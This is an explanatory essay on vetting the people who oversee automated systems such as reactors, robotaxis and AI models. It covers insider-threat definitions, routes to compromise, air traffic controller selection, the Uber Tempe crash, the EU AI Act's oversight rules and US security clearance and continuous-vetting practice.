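# Vetting the people who oversee automated systems: what screening can and cannot prevent, and how to respond to sabotage

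## What a compromised operator is

Nuclear power plants, driverless taxis and large AI models run mostly by themselves, but people oversee them and can step in. An operator is a person authorized to supervise, change, stop or override an automated system. Companies and governments grant this power for safety, but they also vet operators because anyone who has it could seriously damage the system. Vetting is the whole process of judging, before and after hiring, whether a person should be trusted with access. Screening is the part of vetting that applies the same check or test to everyone in a group to pick out a few to reject or examine more closely.

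The nuclear industry, the airlines and the intelligence agencies have dealt with compromised operators for decades, much longer than the companies that run driverless cars or build AI models.

### The work of an operator

Operators monitor a system, approve its next steps, modify it and stop it, though few jobs include all four powers in equal measure.

Operators in a nuclear reactor's control room watch the instruments, raise and lower the power, and can shut the reactor down by hand. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), anyone who manipulates a licensed reactor's controls must personally hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

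The remote staff of driverless cars have much more limited power. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes agents who neither drive nor continuously watch any car. They answer questions that a car sends them, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. About 70 agents were on duty at any moment in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Other companies allow more. Tesla told a US senator's staff that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

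An operator can cause harm by giving an automated system bad advice, even without controlling it directly. All seven companies that Markey questioned assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

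An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed, and its developer usually adds written instructions, called prompts, that steer how it responds. An engineer at an AI company with permission to alter the weights or the prompts can change the model's behavior for every user at once, without touching any machinery or visibly breaking anything. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and the AI researcher Sarah Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep amending the instructions until the system starts to misbehave. They also describe a malign insider who plants harmful instructions on purpose. The altered text might look much the same in both cases.

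### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists call such people insiders, but they disagree about what the word means. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left the organization.

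Martin and Mercer use the term "human insider" much more narrowly, for "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", which most employees never do.

Britain's protective security agency once reserved the word "insider" for people who exploited their access or intended to. In May 2023 the agency, by then renamed the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), switched to a definition close to the American one. NPSA explained that any organization with people has risk, and that staff can cause harm without meaning to, as well as by setting out to exploit their access. Martin considers both definitions legitimate, but warns in *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, an article for the British security research centre CREST, that they mean very different things.

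An employer vetting operators has to start from everyone who could do harm and then look among them for the few who will, so it is clearer to give the two groups separate names. An insider is anyone who could use authorized access to harm the organization that granted it. Every operator is an insider from the first day at work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that advises states on nuclear security, breaks the insider's advantage into access, authority and knowledge. An insider need not have all of them. In IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, the example is a headquarters manager who rarely enters the plant but can sign a counterfeit delivery order. (The IAEA uses "operator" for the company that holds the licence. Here it always means an individual.)

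A compromised operator is one whose actions serve a hostile, coerced, deluded or deceived purpose instead of the job. This definition is narrower than the American wording, since most insiders are not compromised. It also avoids an awkwardness in Martin's, which covers people who betray trust unwittingly. Someone who follows a forged instruction in good faith has hardly betrayed anyone in the ordinary sense, but they are compromised because an attacker is now using their access, even though they don't share the attacker's purpose. An operator can therefore be compromised and blameless, which matters when considering punishment.

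### Five routes to compromise

Martin and Mercer compare known insiders by, among other things, whether they meant to do harm, whether an outsider was directing them, and whether they turned before or after joining. Those variables give four of the routes below. Illness does not fit these variables well, because a delusional person may act deliberately, alone and for reasons no longer based on fact. The routes differ most in when a check could find evidence of them.

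Some people join an organization in order to do harm. They are the only compromised operators who already have a hostile purpose when they apply, so a check before hiring comes at the right time. The IAEA recommends verifying the applicant's identity, confirming work history and qualifications with earlier employers and schools, and assessing trustworthiness. These checks could expose a false name or an invented career, but an applicant backed by a foreign intelligence service may have neither. Martin and Mercer judge joining with hostile intent to be less common than turning after hiring. However, they are counting known cases, and Martin cautions in the CREST article that such counts mostly measure how good an organization is at detection. A well-supported infiltrator would probably be missing from the count.

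Most known insiders turned after they were hired, so no test at hiring could have found a hostile intention. At most, it could have found a trait or circumstance that made a later turn somewhat more likely. The real opportunity to stop them comes after a grievance, debt or new political conviction takes hold and before they act. CISA describes insiders who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or over losing their job.

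The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) examines about 1,100 US cases of malicious insiders, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected mostly from federal criminal courts. Only 51 of the insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of being disgruntled, but 34 of those 51 sabotaged computer systems. Visible anger was therefore a poor guide to malicious insiders in general, most of whom were probably after money, but it seems to have been much more closely linked to sabotage. The figures don't include the share of all saboteurs who had been visibly angry, which would be most useful to a manager, and they leave out cases that were settled or dismissed.

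Coercion can compromise an operator who has no wish to harm anybody. An outsider threatens to expose a secret or hurt a relative unless the operator cooperates. A check at hiring can sometimes find the weak point, such as heavy debts, but it cannot detect a threat that nobody has made yet. The coercion has to be noticed between the first threat and the act, and the victim, who is best placed to notice it, has strong reasons to keep quiet. Whether victims come forward probably depends a good deal on what they expect to happen to them if they do. In the Carnegie Mellon cases, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders, or 14.0%. That figure presumably includes people who willingly took a bribe, so it is weak evidence of how common coercion is.

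A deceived operator is still trying to do the job. The IAEA calls this person an unwitting insider and gives the example of an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. Background checks find nothing, before or after hiring, because there is nothing wrong with the person. The only thing to check is the request itself when it arrives, by verifying who sent it and whether a second channel confirms it. Better forgeries make this harder. CISA added material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

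Persuasion belongs with deception, except that a persuaded operator knows the act breaks the rules and has come to think it right, perhaps over months of conversation with someone who wanted that result. Colleagues might notice this change in outlook, whereas an operator fooled for an afternoon would show no such change.

The last route is serious illness. The IAEA notes that a mental health issue may lead a person to develop the motive for a malicious act, and Martin's examples of insiders include suicidal airline pilots who crashed their aircraft with everyone on board. A medical examination at hiring can find an illness that the applicant already has and does not hide. Detecting one that starts ten years later depends on repeat examinations, colleagues, and the operator's willingness to tell a doctor. Almost nobody with a mental illness is dangerous at work, so a diagnosis alone is weak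 evidence that someone is dangerous.

Real cases mix these routes. An outsider can trick an operator into a small breach and then blackmail them with it, and an angry employee is easier to recruit than a contented one. Martin objects to the idea of the "rotten apple" for this reason. He argues that harmful behavior grows out of personal factors, outside pressures, a trigger and an opportunity, and that an employer who looks only for bad people will miss most of these causes.

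### Sabotage, error, refusal and disclosure

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a system or its output. The definition includes output because an engineer can make an AI model's answers wrong while leaving it running smoothly. Official definitions agree on intent but differ on who or what is harmed. CISA's definition covers deliberate harm to an organization's physical or virtual infrastructure. NRC's *Radiological sabotage* applies the term to any deliberate act against a nuclear plant or transport that could endanger the public through radiation, even if no one is harmed.

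Intent is also the hardest part to establish. CISA's examples of sabotage include failing to follow maintenance procedures, and a valve deliberately left unserviced looks just like one that somebody forgot to service. An investigator may need weeks to determine whether the neglect was deliberate, but the employer has to decide within the hour whether the operator keeps access.

A careless operator is not a compromised one. The Michigan agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus, and nothing in the investigators' preliminary account suggests it was more than a mistake. Carelessness can also be willful, as when staff who are short of time skip steps they know are compulsory. Their conduct still counts as error because they do not intend to harm the system. CISA and NPSA reasonably count such people as a source of insider risk, since a careless act can do as much damage as a hostile one. But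 training and better design, which help with mistakes, do little about betrayal.

An operator who openly refuses an order is not compromised, even if the refusal is unreasonable, because the employer knows about it and can argue, reassign the work or dismiss the person. Hiding the refusal makes it sabotage, as when an engineer agrees to build something and then secretly builds it to fail. A control-room operator who announces a refusal in the middle of an emergency, with nobody to take over, may cause the same harm as a saboteur. This is still refusal, but an employer can fairly treat it as dangerous.

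Whistleblowers are harder to classify. CISA lists unauthorized disclosure among the behaviors of an insider threat, separately from sabotage, and on that wording an employee who gives a regulator evidence of a hidden defect without permission could count as a threat. CISA is right to separate the two, because disclosure leaves the system working as before, but whether the discloser is compromised depends on whom the disclosure serves. Somebody who reports a danger to the authority responsible for preventing it is arguably doing the job better than the employer is. By contrast, the IAEA describes a "passive" insider who only supplies information to an attacker, and that operator is compromised even without touching the plant.

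Under US nuclear law, an operator can break a rule to prevent harm and still be doing the job. The eCFR allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. At existing power reactors, at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, as NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains.

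Sincerity cannot settle whether an operator is compromised, because a deluded operator, or one persuaded by a clever outsider, may also believe that he is saving lives. The nuclear rule adds a second qualified person who hears the reason before the operator acts. When there is no time for that, a fair test is whether the operator acted openly and reported it at once.

Defining compromise by "the job" has a weakness, because somebody has to say what the job is. If the employer alone decides, an operator who refuses to take part in something terrible is disloyal by definition. Reactor operators have some protection because their licence comes from a public regulator and obliges them to protect public safety as well as serve the company. Remote staff for driverless cars have no similar protection, and Markey's investigators found no federal standards for their work. Engineers at AI companies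 hold no such licence either. For now, their companies mostly decide whether they are loyal objectors or compromised insiders.

### The two questions

When an operator commits sabotage, people tend to ask how that person got the job and then call for punishment. Whether screening could have prevented the hire and what punishment is appropriate are both harder questions than they seem.

The first question is whether screening could have kept this person out. It could have only if a warning sign existed on the day of the check, the check could detect it, and the same rule would not have turned away many harmless applicants who showed the same sign. A sign that looks obvious afterwards may not meet these conditions. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people whom a screen flags. A false positive is a harmless person whom the screen flags. The base rate is the share of the screened group who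 are dangerous, and when it is tiny, even an accurate screen flags mostly harmless people.

Whether removing or jailing the operator is enough depends on the goal. Dismissal ends a person's authorized access, and prison keeps them away from other systems for a time, but the reactor still has to be repaired and any altered line in a model's instructions still has to be found. The answer also depends on how the operator was compromised. Jailing an infiltrator removes the hostile party or at least one of its members, but if the operator was deceived, the deceiver is still free to deceive the next person on the shift.

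## Choosing operators for ability, and having enough of them

An employer hiring an operator has to find out both whether the applicant can do the work and whether it can trust them with the access. The Waymo agent who gave a wrong answer about a school bus was by all appearances loyal, and an infiltrator from a foreign intelligence service might be the most able applicant. Aptitude tests don't detect disloyalty, and a clean criminal record doesn't show that someone can keep track of a dozen aircraft at once.

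Employers also learn much more about ability than about trustworthiness. They can test applicants on a sample of the work, and trainers see within months who is coping. But employers have to infer trustworthiness from a person's past, and they rarely find out whether they were right, because hardly anyone betrays their trust.

### How the United States picks air traffic controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs US air traffic controllers, tests applicants' ability and trustworthiness separately. Controllers keep aircraft apart using radar and automatic conflict alerts. Applicants without experience must pass an aptitude exam, a medical examination and a security check. The aptitude exam is a computer test of memory, spatial reasoning and divided attention. In one exercise, candidates stop moving objects from colliding while they do arithmetic. The medical examination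 covers eyesight, hearing, heart disease and mental health, and the security check covers the applicant's past.

John (2026) reports in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* that the FAA is also allowed to hire only US citizens, while Australia and Qatar recruit controllers abroad. The citizenship rule is unrelated to ability, and whatever it adds to security, it shrinks the pool of able people.

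Many of the people who pass all this still fail in training. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, from the FAA, forecast that the agency would hire 2,200 trainees in fiscal 2026 and lose 743 at its training academy, about a third. It forecast almost the same proportion for the next two years, plus more than 200 losses a year among trainees who had moved on to a working facility. The FAA expected to lose only 165 controllers in 2026 to resignation, removal and death combined, so few of those can be dismissals for misconduct. In February 2026 the transport department's inspector general opened an inquiry into the high failure rates, according to Reuters' *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026).

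Scripps News' *FAA chief predicts fewer air traffic control delays this summer* gives a much lower success rate, with about 2% of recruits finishing. That is probably a share of all applicants, since the FAA's forecasts imply that more than half of the people it hires will qualify.

From 2014 to 2018 the FAA required applicants to pass an online biographical questionnaire before they could take the aptitude exam. It had previously drawn many recruits from the military and from colleges with approved air traffic courses, but in February 2014 it opened the job to the general public and introduced the questionnaire. Roughly nine in ten applicants failed it and could not go on to the aptitude exam, even if they had scored well on that exam before. The questions covered such things as school sports and grades, and one gave credit to people whose worst high school subject had been science.

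The FAA defended the questionnaire as a validated predictor of success in the job. Rejected applicants sued in 2015, alleging that the agency had designed it to raise the share of Black recruits at the expense of better-qualified candidates. Congress exempted veterans and graduates of the approved courses from the questionnaire in 2016, and the FAA dropped it for everyone in 2018.

Whatever the motive, the order of the tests was a mistake. Personnel psychologists use life-history questions, and some of these predict performance modestly. But a weak test that comes first and fails 90% of applicants rejects most of the people a stronger test would have picked. If the answers were unrelated to ability, the questionnaire would have rejected nine in ten of the best candidates.

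### What a shortage does to rest and training

In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers, roughly one in eight short of its target of 12,563. Under the earlier target of 14,633, the gap would have been about 3,600. The FAA lowered the target mainly by reducing the number of controllers it assumes it must employ for each position it needs to fill, after allowing for leave and training, from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target scales with this factor, the change alone would bring 14,633 down to about 12,800.

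The new factor followed a review by the National Academies that Congress had ordered. Flying reports that the controllers' union had no part in the new plan and disputes its staffing model. The union prefers an earlier model that calls for more controllers, according to PolitiFact.

The FAA argues that it uses its controllers badly. They spent an average of 4.01 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008, and local managers still draw up the schedules by hand. The agency calculates that raising that average above five hours would give it the staffing it needs. Staff are also in the wrong places. In September 2025, Seattle's approach control had 30 certified controllers against a target of 50, while the tower at Akron-Canton in Ohio had 19 against a target of 15. The FAA is probably right that better scheduling would help, but directing traffic for an extra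 hour per shift would require more concentration from people who are already tired.

Overtime has filled the gap so far. Its cost rose from $53 million in fiscal 2013 to $259 million in 2025, and the overtime rate rose from 1.7% to 7.3%. *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* (Cooper, 2026) reports that controllers worked 2.2 million hours of overtime in 2024, and many of them work six-day weeks. The FAA concedes that overtime on this scale is far beyond reasonable and causes fatigue, burnout and resignations, and those resignations worsen the shortage.

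Short staffing also slows training. Facilities use partly qualified trainees to cover positions, and the FAA acknowledges that trainees who do this regularly take longer to certify. Recruits may also quit. Reuters reports that the agency lost 400 to 500 trainees around the government shutdown of autumn 2025. It still hired 2,235 in fiscal 2026, slightly more than planned, according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026), but they will need two to three years to qualify.

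There is much clearer evidence of lost rest than of lowered entry standards. The FAA has cut its hiring process from eight steps to five, in some cases saving more than four months, but this does not necessarily make it less rigorous. The agency says that college graduates who skip the academy under a newer scheme must meet the same aptitude, medical and security requirements as other recruits.

Double staffing is hard when people are scarce. In March 2011 the only controller on the overnight shift at Reagan National Airport in Washington fell asleep, and two airliners landed without contact with the tower. He was an experienced supervisor on his fourth consecutive night shift, so no test of ability would have excluded him. The FAA responded by adding a second overnight controller at 27 towers, which required 27 more controllers every night of the year.

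### Test drivers and remote staff

Besides remote staff, companies that develop driverless cars employ test drivers, who sit in the car ready to take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates both.

The California DMV (2026) set out the conditions for test drivers in its last draft of new rules, which the state adopted in April. A test driver must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs disqualifies a person for ten years. Companies must also enrol their test drivers in a state scheme that monitors driving records, and immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions.

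All these conditions concern driving. Somebody with an old conviction for fraud or robbery could meet them all. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a test driver has to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and be able to take over immediately. A driving record is reasonable evidence of how someone drives, but weaker evidence of how well they supervise an automated vehicle.

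Remote staff attracted little public attention until Senator Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. The replies from Aurora (2026) and the six other companies describe the following arrangements.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Checks the company described | Shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Five years' driving history, clean record, drug and alcohol test | 12 hours |
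| May Mobility | Michigan | Criminal and driving records, sex offender database | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | Background check | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | Clean driving record, regular drug tests | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Criminal and driving records, drug test | About 7½ working hours, at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | Criminal record, five clean years of driving, drug test, colour vision and spatial tests | About 9 hours |
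| Zoox | United States | Background check, driving record, drug test | Not given |

Aurora and Nuro may run criminal checks that they did not mention. None of the seven companies described testing applicants for sustained attention. They manage attention after hiring, through breaks, bans on personal phones and supervision. May Mobility asks its agents before each shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. Every three months, Waymo tests a random 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol.

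Only Waymo gave a staffing figure. It has about 70 agents on duty, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty, since each request takes seconds and the cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. Outsiders cannot check, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and good English, and Waymo trains them in US road rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one. The evidence for this complaint about competence is thin, and the agent in the school bus case was in Michigan, not the Philippines.

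Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, raises a security concern about remote staff seeing live footage of Washington in Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026). Waymo's usual reply is that its cars can refuse unsafe guidance. This partly addresses sabotage, but it doesn't stop an agent who only watches and passes on what the cameras record.

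A California bill, SB 1246, would require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines a remote driver as someone who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time, and a remote assistant as someone who gives advice. Waymo's staff in the Philippines appear to be assistants, so the requirement would probably not apply to them.

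### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. Until about five months earlier, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to log what the system did. It then chose to give both tasks to one person, and a shortage of recruits does not seem to have forced the change.

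The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in.

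Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. Investigators found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking towards a phone that was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages on another device.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard adequately against their complacency, and it criticized Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing its operators. After the crash, it went back to two operators per car and began monitoring their attention in real time.

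Journalists soon reported that Vasquez had served more than four years in prison for attempted robbery and for false statements in a claim for unemployment benefits. A stricter background check would have kept her out of the job, but the convictions were many years old and had no obvious connection with looking away from the road. Uber would have put somebody else alone in the same seat on the same long, repetitive route, with nobody reviewing the recordings. The crash is therefore fairly strong evidence for adding a second person or live monitoring, but poor evidence for tougher criminal checks.

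Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Some critics see this outcome as a company avoiding blame by letting its operator take it.

### Can a hiring test find people who stay alert?

Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, when British radar operators on long patrols missed signals they could easily see when fresh. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in experiments published in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

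Later researchers tried to identify in advance the people whose vigilance would decline least. Lauren Reinerman-Jones and colleagues reviewed these attempts in *Selection for vigilance assignments* (2011) and found that they had little success, with personality questionnaires doing especially badly. They thought it more promising to give candidates a short, demanding task and measure how they respond to it. Like the controllers' aptitude exam, this would test a sample of the work, but a short sample gives only limited evidence of how someone will perform in the fourth hour.

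Tiredness also makes performance harder to predict. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2004) kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions. Some deteriorated much more than others, and they tended to be the same people each time, so the vulnerability seems to be a stable trait. Their performance when rested did not predict it, and applicants usually take hiring tests when rested.

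The largest obstacle to choosing operators for ability may be that people normally stop paying close attention to a reliable machine. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it. If nearly everyone is susceptible, an employer gains little by looking for the few people who are not.

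A good controller may not make a good monitor. The controllers' exam favors people who can handle too much happening at once, but a test driver has to cope with hours in which almost nothing happens. An employer could reasonably use a trial task to reject applicants who do very badly, and rely on short shifts, a second person or a camera for everyone else.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run road traffic or electricity supply, or that sort job applicants. Cars are mostly outside these rules because separate vehicle legislation covers them.

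Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

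Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

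Neither article requires an employer to check an overseer's trustworthiness, so the Act deals almost entirely with ability. It addresses attention by calling for awareness of over-reliance, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions and training do not prevent people from deferring to automated advice. "Necessary support" could mean enough colleagues and enough rest, but the Act sets no minimum number of overseers and no maximum shift. An organization could assign one well-trained person to watch a system all night and still argue that it had complied.

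## How background checks and reliability programs work

A background investigation examines someone's past to decide whether to trust them with access. A reliability program certifies people in dangerous jobs, keeps observing them at work, and can suspend them the same day. The US government does both on a large scale and publishes most of its rules.

### From the form to the decision

Americans can apply for a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, only if an agency sponsors them for a particular job. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit, Annex I*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the RAND research institute, describes the steps that follow: a questionnaire, a first round of database checks, an investigation, a decision, and then automated checks for as long as the person stays. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA)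 carries out more than 95% of the government's investigations. It completed over 2.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

Applicants for a security clearance fill out Standard Form 86, or SF-86. According to *Completing and Reviewing the Questionnaire for National Security Position SF-86*, the 2010 revision had 29 sections, and some answers led to further questions. Applicants list their homes, schools, jobs, relatives and foreign contacts, and answer questions about arrests, debts, drugs and mental health. They also name people who can confirm the details. DCSA's *Common SF-86 Errors and Mistakes* (2021) recommends naming neighbors, roommates and landlords, and rules out spouses.

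The form is mostly a list of things for an investigator to verify. It works well against people who lie about something that left a record, such as a dismissal or a bankruptcy, but badly against a careful liar whose secrets left none. An honest applicant with an untidy past may look worse on paper than that liar. The government tries to offset this by treating a lie as worse than most of the things people lie about. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants that hiding past drug use can raise more serious concerns than the drug use itself.

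DCSA has started to replace the SF-86 with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The agency collected only about 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, so nearly all applicants still fill out the SF-86.

The first database checks cover identity, citizenship, credit, and federal financial and law enforcement records. Each check is narrower than its name suggests. An identity check confirms that a name, birth date and Social Security number belong together, but not that they belong to the person who supplied them. Fingerprints come closer to confirming this because they tie the record to a body, but they expose an impostor only if the police or another agency already holds prints for the impostor or for the real owner of the name.

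A criminal records check finds arrests and convictions that police reported, so it misses offenders who were never caught. A credit check finds loans, missed payments and bankruptcies, which matter because a desperate debtor is easier to bribe or threaten. It misses money owed to a relative or a criminal. It also doesn't show the reason for a debt, which matters a good deal to adjudicators, the officials who make the decision. They treat unpaid hospital bills more leniently than gambling losses.

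An agency can let someone start work after a preliminary decision based on the form, the fingerprints and the quickest checks, while the rest of the investigation continues. About 80% of workers start before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data.

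Interim access is reasonable when the investigation actually follows. In January 2025, President Trump authorized top-level interim clearances for White House staff for up to six months. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* recounts a press report that one of his closest aides then worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process and repeatedly declined to begin it. She has since received a clearance.

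In the full investigation, an investigator verifies the form, collects records and, for more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. Interviews are the only part likely to reveal heavy drinking, a violent temper or unexplained money, but they depend on what acquaintances have noticed and are willing to tell a stranger. Friends may protect the applicant, and a former landlord may remember only that the applicant paid the rent.

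Investigators ask about foreign contacts to find divided loyalties, and relatives or property abroad that a foreign government could use as leverage. There is no blacklist of countries, and dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. The answers can show that an applicant is vulnerable to coercion before anyone has tried it. They help much less against an infiltrator, who will not disclose ties to the intelligence service that sent them. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also use a polygraph, whose accuracy is in serious doubt, but most agencies do not.

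Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Investigations have since become faster. The fastest 90% of initial high-risk investigations took 157 days in summer 2025 and 67 in spring 2026, or 82 with the slowest cases included. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is also testing AI on what an official called "little tiny decisions", which then go to a human, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*.

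An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency makes the decision, not the investigator. Adjudicators follow the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD-4, 2017). The guidelines cover thirteen areas: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. For each area, they describe the concern, the facts that raise it and the facts that reduce it.

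Adjudicators must weigh all of this together, including how long ago something happened, how old the person was and whether they have changed. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. However, the directive does not allow an agency to hold mental health counseling alone against someone, or to reject anyone solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph.

SEAD-4 acknowledges its central weakness, that "there is no positive test for allegiance," only negative indicators such as support for sabotage or terrorism. A clearance therefore means that investigators made the standard checks and found nothing bad enough to refuse. This is useful because it removes some people with serious debts, addictions or hostile connections. But somebody who plans sabotage and has told nobody will produce the same file as somebody with no such plan.

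### Checks that continue after hiring

Until recently the government repeated the investigation every five to ten years, depending on the job, and relied on employees to report anything important in between, which many did not do. Continuous vetting replaces this cycle with automated checks on people who already have access. It is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018.

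The system searches for terrorism links, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit problems, public records and agency-specific information. When it produces an alert, DCSA staff check that the alert is valid and concerns the right person, then investigate if it seems serious. They may help the employee deal with the problem, or the agency may suspend or revoke the clearance, as DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes.

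Early results supported the change. In 2021 the system found that an employee was wanted for attempted murder, five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). That year, ClearanceJobs Blog reported 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, around 8,000 of whom had not reported the problem themselves as the rules required. Agencies told GAO that up-to-date information was the reform's main benefit.

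DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Cleared contractors now fill in an updated questionnaire every five years, under a policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, puts enrolment in continuous vetting at 78%, although Walsh and colleagues describe all federal personnel as enrolled. Everyone is due to be enrolled by September 2028. Among people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, enrolment was 54%. The council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

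One reason for the delay is that the computer system meant to run the vetting is unfinished. The Defense Department expected to finish it in 2019 and now expects to finish in 2027. The department had spent $2.4 billion by 2024, partly on maintaining the old systems, and projects spending another $2.2 billion through 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed reported that the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

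Alerts have meanwhile risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025, according to Czyz. The number of alert cases waiting for a full investigation tripled in a single quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, so the department must be counting something broader. It rated 92% of them low risk and 2% high risk, and took 13 days on average to review one. Even 2% is around 10,000 high-risk alerts a quarter, and a security officer can't tell from a list that long which of these people might harm anything.

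The delays affect harmless people too. A security executive at the contractor ManTech complained in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped employees from moving to new posts.

The more basic limit is that an automated check can read only what someone has recorded. Arrests are recorded, and ClearanceJobs Blog (2024) reported that an FBI service that notifies agencies of new criminal history produced 2,232 alerts during part of 2024, when it covered about 602,000 enrolled people. Resentment over a missed promotion, a blackmailer's first message and a gradual change of political conviction create no record outside the workplace. Continuous vetting is therefore good at catching debt and crime, which sometimes precede betrayal, but poor at catching the kind of grievance linked to sabotage in the Carnegie Mellon cases.

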